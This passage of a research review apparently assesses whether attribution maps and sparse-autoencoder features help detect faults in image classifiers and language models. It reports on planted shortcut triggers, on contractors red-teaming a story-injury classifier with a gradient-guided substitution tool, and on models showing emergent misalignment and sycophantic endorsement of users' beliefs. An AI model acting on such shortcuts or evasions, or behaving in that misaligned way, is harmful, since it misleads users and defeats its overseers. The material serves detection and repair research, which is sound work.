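| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, participants became clearly less willing to recommend the faulty model. Most said the map had not highlighted what they expected. With integrated gradients, they rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal one. Some still recommended the faulty model with every type of map.

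The other faults were random training labels, a scrambled final layer and breeds that the model had never seen. People rejected these models much more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may depend on the task, since people can't spot wrong predictions if they don't recognize the right answer. The study also had no group without maps, so some of the drop for the model with the cue may have come from people noticing that every Chihuahua was in front of the same sky.

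### Searching for a cue that nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later filled that gap in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, and varied whether people knew what to look for. They planted three cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or named dog breeds.

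They calculated three main measures, all using SSIM. One compares the faulty network's maps of pictures containing the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. This tests whether a method reveals a known cue. The "cause for concern" measure compares maps from the faulty and normal networks on pictures without the cue, where a high value means that a developer would see nothing unusual. The false-alarm measure compares the two networks on pictures with the cue, where a high value means that the normal network's maps look as suspicious as the faulty one's. A variant compares the normal network's maps with the ideal map directly. For bone age and the hospital tag, they found:

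| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: faulty network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern: both networks, no tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: both networks, with tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm variant: normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

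The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it to a large extent when the network ignored it. On dog pictures, plain gradients even came closer to the ideal map for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). This agrees with the watermark experiments. All four methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

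Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. The cause-for-concern figures support this only for guided backpropagation. The figures for the other three methods are low, meaning that the two networks' maps of untagged X-rays looked quite different. But two normal networks might differ as much, and a developer with only one network has nothing to compare it with. Even if a developer noticed the difference, it wouldn't show that a tag was responsible.

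In the accompanying study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. Some participants saw only predictions. Others also saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training pictures or the results of a concept-based method called TCAV. TCAV takes example pictures of something a person can name, such as stripes, and measures how much the output depends on it. The median ratings were:

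| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad maps lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3, whether or not people knew about possible cues. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, the typical participant had doubts but did not reject the model. The only group that rejected it knew about the cues and had the concept-based explanations.

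That success is also less impressive because people who know the cue can test for it directly. To establish which networks were faulty, the researchers added the cue to clean pictures from other classes and counted how often the network's answer switched to the class associated with the cue. They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% of answers switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

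### Why a map cannot show a missing tag

A map can only assign scores to parts of the picture it is given. Suppose a network adds 10·ReLU(t − 0.5) to the score for one age group, where t is 0 without a hospital tag and 1 with a clear one. A clear tag then adds 5 points. On an untagged X-ray, the gradient is 0 because the function is flat at t = 0. Occlusion also gives 0 because there is no tag to cover, and integrated gradients give 0 from a baseline without a tag. A baseline with a tag would give −5, which is correct because the X-ray's score is 5 points lower without the tag. But nobody would choose that baseline unless they already suspected the tag.

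In the textbook demonstration with cars and cats, Grad-CAM often marked the corner where the marker would have been, but a reader would see only an empty corner and have to guess what belonged there. When the background is blurred, a map can mark it but doesn't show whether the network responds to the blur or to the scenery.

This supports Casper's objection that maps reveal little about inputs unlike those already tried. But it doesn't give exemplar analysis an advantage, because someone who inspects untagged X-rays with correct predictions won't find the tag without maps either. The objection is also stronger for trojans than for ordinary spurious cues, which often appear in the test pictures, as the tag on the horse pictures did.

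### Maps compared with examples

The evidence on how maps compare with exemplar analysis is still indirect. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), which found that maps were no more effective on image tasks than showing people the most similar training pictures. Adebayo and colleagues do not describe the study as a search for model faults, so it only partly answers Casper's question.

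Their own study of 200 people comes closer, and its results slightly favor maps. Among people who had not heard about possible cues, the median rating with SmoothGrad was one point lower for the faulty model than for the normal one. With training pictures, the median rating was 3 for both models. But an algorithm chose those pictures by their estimated influence on a prediction, so using them was not exemplar analysis in Casper's sense.

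Looking at individual examples can also fail to reveal faults. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an experiment by Groce and colleagues in which people looked at many of a text classifier's mistakes without noticing serious problems in its data. Ranking training pictures can work where maps do poorly. In a small test in the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues ranked training pictures by how much each one influenced the network's loss on that same picture, and had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find mislabeled ones.

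The method in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which combines such rankings with maps, first measures how strongly a training picture affects a test prediction:

S = cos(∇_θ L(training picture), ∇_θ L(test picture))

L is the model's loss and θ its parameters. If S is positive, a small training step on the training picture should also reduce the loss on the test picture, and if S is negative, the step should increase that loss. The gradient of S with respect to the training picture's pixels gives a map of that picture. In one check, a training step that used only the top 10% of pixels in helpful pictures reduced the test loss by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 for a random 10%.

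The paper applies this to two faults. In one, a network had mistaken a sheep for a dog. Of the two training pictures most responsible, the first showed a Dalmatian that looked like the sheep, and the second showed both a dog and a sheep. The map of the second picture marked the dog, which suggests how a picture containing a sheep could push the network toward the wrong answer. The list of influential pictures would not have made this clear without the map.

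In the other case, the researchers planted a red square in the corner of training pictures of sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM marked the sheep in a misclassified test picture, but it couldn't reveal the cause of the error because the square wasn't in that picture. The new method searched the training data instead, retrieved a picture of a sheep with the square, and marked the square. But the researchers interpreted these maps themselves and already knew about the square, and anyone looking through the training pictures of sheep would have quickly noticed it.

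## Attribution on language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attribution map for text gives each token a score. Early tests of these maps used classifiers that sort short texts into two groups.

### Tests on text classifiers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one version of the test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers on new inputs, then predicted again after reviewing the same 16 examples with explanations added. In the other, they saw an input with the model's answer and predicted its answer to an edited copy. The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, so participants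 couldn't do well by guessing the true label.

LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points when the model predicted income from a table of personal data. On movie reviews, it raised accuracy by only 0.99 points, from about 63%, with a margin of error of almost 10 points. Participants still gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods for text (4.78 out of 7), but the ratings did not predict who would answer correctly.

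The first round of this test resembles the exemplar analysis that Casper recommends, and adding LIME gave no measurable benefit on text. But the study tested whether people could predict a model's answers, which is a different task from finding its faults. It also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain on the income data.

Scores for single words can mislead. In one example, a sentiment model classified a review as positive, and LIME gave the review's top five words weights below 0.04, suggesting that no single word mattered much. Yet an edit that changed three of those words flipped the classification to negative.

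Some later studies replace the human participants with a language model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that such a model can bypass the explanations, in which case its accuracy is a poor measure of their value.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, ran planted-fault tests on text by inserting special tokens into some training texts and making those tokens determine the label. The label depended on a single token in the simplest case, on the presence of two tokens in another, and on the order of two tokens in the third. The resulting models correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts containing these tokens, compared with 50% for models without this training, so they had learned the planted shortcuts.

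The researchers then measured what share of the top-scoring tokens in each map belonged to the shortcut. They used BERT, a 2018 model with the same basic design as today's chatbots, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. For short movie reviews, the shares were:

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
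| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, masked or unknown token as baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

When the shortcut was an ordered pair, the best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Results also depended on small choices within a method, such as how to reduce a token's gradient to one score. The gradient is a list of numbers because the model represents each token as a list of numbers. For a gradient of (3, −3), the Euclidean length is about 4.2 but the mean is 0. Across all the datasets and shortcuts, using the length gave shares of 0.87 to 1.00 on BERT, while using the mean gave 0.34 to 0.46.

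Bastings and colleagues recommend that developers first decide what kind of shortcut they suspect, then run a test like this one to choose a method. That is sensible advice for a known type of fault, but a developer who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut would not know which saliency map to trust. The test also used only texts that contained the shortcut.

### Searching for a safety classifier's mistakes

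The one success Casper acknowledged came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. They then paid contractors to write harmful continuations that the classifier would accept, and trained it further on them.

Reading test examples would have been a slow way to find such mistakes. At the strict threshold the researchers eventually chose, the first version of the classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 harmful passages in a test set of about 100,000.

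Their tool highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients. When a contractor clicked on a token, it also offered plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's injury score. The average time to find one mistake was:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on contractors' examples | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After training on them | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

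The tool saved 35% to 41% of the contractors' time. The repair also seems to have worked, at least against this kind of attack, since the times in the second row are longer. But nobody tested the highlights alone, and the sorted replacements may account for most of the saving because they show a contractor directly which edit will work. Ziegler and colleagues call the timing experiment a test of the substitution tool and leave the relative value of its parts to future work.

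Casper's reservations about the human effort and the narrow search still apply. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to do the contractors' job but failed, although language models have improved greatly since. The contractors also tended to produce borderline cases. Researchers using the same tool found clearer failures because they searched differently, so success depended partly on the user's skill.

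### Why a model chose the wrong token

A chatbot's answer consists of many tokens, so a developer first has to decide which one to explain. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, look for the earliest token at which an answer goes wrong, and pair it with a token that would have kept the answer on track. They then explain the difference between the model's scores for the two:

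Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

A version of LRP distributes this difference over the input tokens. A positive score means the token favored the wrong output, and a negative score means it favored the right one. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the model wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a clearly negative score. It had one in a larger model, but not in the model that made the mistake.

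The researchers applied this to failures on four standard benchmarks. The main comparison used only small models, with at most 4 billion parameters, and a separate analysis of training checkpoints used a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Usable token pair | Average input length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 54 tokens |
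| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 tokens |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 116 tokens |
| EvalPlus | Coding | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 169 tokens |

The researchers excluded most failures before the analysis began. On IFEval and GAIA2, the main reason was that they could not find a single replacement token that corrected the answer. They could have relaxed this requirement, and in a small check with other replacement tokens, the maps mostly highlighted the same inputs. But many failures probably build up over several steps, and a map for one token would not explain those.

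Tan and colleagues judged that the map alone was enough to explain most of the usable failures in instruction following, tool use and coding. Usually, a relevant part of the input had too little influence. Mathematics failures were much harder to explain. In one problem, the model correctly wrote that 1.0175 to the 20th power is about 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The cause lies in how the model computed the power, which scores on the input tokens do not show. Many mathematics failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced influence from layer to layer.

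These judgments are partly subjective. Before discussing their definitions, the two annotators agreed in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases on whether the map explained the failure. Agreement on EvalPlus later rose to 88%. The annotators also knew the right answer, which makes it easier to see which words should have mattered.

A masking test gave firmer evidence. In 60 failures, the researchers masked the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with their method and 3.7 with plain gradients. But the token the model then preferred did not have to be correct, and the researchers did not compare the maps with masking each token on its own, which would take only 54 runs of a small model for a 54-token prompt. The case for attribution is stronger with 12,000 tokens, where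 trying every token would take much more compute and reading the whole input would be tedious.

### From input tokens to internal features

Researchers can also attribute an output to something inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them correspond to a recognizable topic or tone.

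*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) uses such features to study why a model sometimes gives bad answers. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, and d the direction of a feature. Let L be the loss on a particular answer, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. One could test whether the feature contributed to the answer by replacing the amount of the feature in the activation, a·d, with its average, ā·d, and measuring how much L rises.

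An exact test would need a separate run of the model for each feature, and OpenAI's autoencoder has about 2 million. The gradient g of L with respect to a provides an estimate for all of them at once. For each unit of movement along d, L changes by about g·d. The replacement moves the activation along d by ā·d − a·d, which equals −(a − ā)·d. Multiplying the two gives the score:

ΔL ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

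Suppose g·d is −0.5 for a feature that is 2 units above its average. Its score is −(−0.5)(2) = 1, so removing it would make the answer less likely. Suppose g·d is −2 for a second feature that is exactly at its average. Its score is −(−2)(0) = 0. Increasing the second feature would have made the answer much more likely, but it did not contribute to this answer. A ranking by gradient alone would put the second feature first.

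The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between a·d and ā·d. If it doesn't, the score can miss an important feature, just as the plain gradient missed the hospital's tag in the two-input example.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the score over the prompt's tokens. They then subtract the score for an acceptable answer to the same prompt, which removes most of what the two answers share, and average the differences over many pairs of answers.

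The researchers tried this on two faulty models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and then behaved badly on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers from the first model and 148 from the second. For each model, they selected the 100 features with the highest scores.

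The researchers checked these features by steering the models, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while a model generates text. Another language model graded the results. Steering many of the features changed how often the bad behavior occurred, both in the faulty models and in models without the fault.

For comparison, the researchers selected another 100 features with the method from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which ranks features by how much more active they are in a faulty model than in a normal one. In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that could steer the behavior, and their average effect was larger. Attribution also requires only the faulty model to rank features.

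The same feature came first in both attribution lists. It responds to heated political argument and is linked to words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Steering with it also increased both faults more than steering with any other feature tested, raising misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. The feature can therefore produce the behavior, but a strong push toward aggressive language might make any model behave badly. Subtracting features from the faulty models is better evidence of what caused the original answers.

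This approach partly addresses Casper's objection that a map describes only one input. A feature for provocative language can be active in thousands of prompts, so results can be averaged across them, whereas a particular word may not appear in the next prompt. Steering also tests a prediction about new answers, which an ordinary attribution map does not provide.

Attribution helps much less with noticing a fault. The researchers needed examples of the bad behavior before they could compute a score, and someone had to recognize those examples as bad. They also already knew that the first fault came from training on inaccurate health information, and the feature doesn't identify that training data. Repairing this kind of fault didn't depend on finding the right feature either. Wang and colleagues found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior, a fix much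 like Bob's in Casper's parable.

### Removing features from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used internal features to repair a classifier trained to infer people's professions from short biographies. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers used attribution to find the features that most influenced its answers. A person then looked at what each feature responded to and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession.

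In the test data, gender and profession were independent. The worst group is the combination of the two on which the classifier performed worst.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| After removing features and retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Marks and colleagues came close to matching the usual repair, which is to collect examples that break the gender pattern, without using any such examples. Casper had asked for competitive results like this on tasks that an engineer would care about. Someone reading the training biographies would probably have noticed the pattern without attribution, though. The method also depends on a person recognizing the cue in the features, and the researchers had chosen a dataset with an obvious one.

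*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) later automated the procedure and turned it into a test of autoencoders, and *SAEBench* (2025) includes that test in a larger benchmark. The score is the gain in accuracy from removing features, divided by the gain from training directly on the intended label. For the overall accuracies in the table, the score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

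*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that autoencoders specialized for the subject raised worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining the classifier. However, its method chose the features automatically, using balanced data and knowledge of the cue. These follow-ups measure how cleanly an autoencoder separates a known cue from everything else. They don't test whether a person would discover an unknown cue, which was the more interesting part of the original method.

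### Comparisons with reading the outputs

OpenAI compared attribution only with another way of ranking internal features, not with the simpler method of showing the good and bad answers to a person or another language model and asking what distinguishes them.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison of two methods for finding systematic differences between two models' responses to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model read the responses and summarized the differences. In the other, a sparse autoencoder identified features that occurred more often in one model's responses. The methods did about equally well at describing differences that held up on new prompts.

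One test used a model that had become misaligned after training on risky financial advice. The language model and the autoencoder both detected the harmful advice, although it appeared in only 3.4% of the held-out cases. Only the language model detected that the misaligned model's responses were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The autoencoder detected more specific patterns, such as a preference for aggressive investment strategies.

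*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reached a more favorable conclusion about autoencoders, which found larger differences at lower cost than two language-model baselines. Kempf and colleagues used an improved baseline, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither comparison tests OpenAI's approach directly, because the autoencoder methods in both count how often features occur in finished text and don't estimate what caused an answer.

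Kempf and colleagues also examined a model with a hidden assumption that its users were female. Both of their methods missed the assumption because it never appeared in the collected responses. The researchers suggest that access to the model's internals could have revealed it. But OpenAI's attribution method would have had the same difficulty with these responses, because it needs answers that display the fault before it can look for the features behind them.
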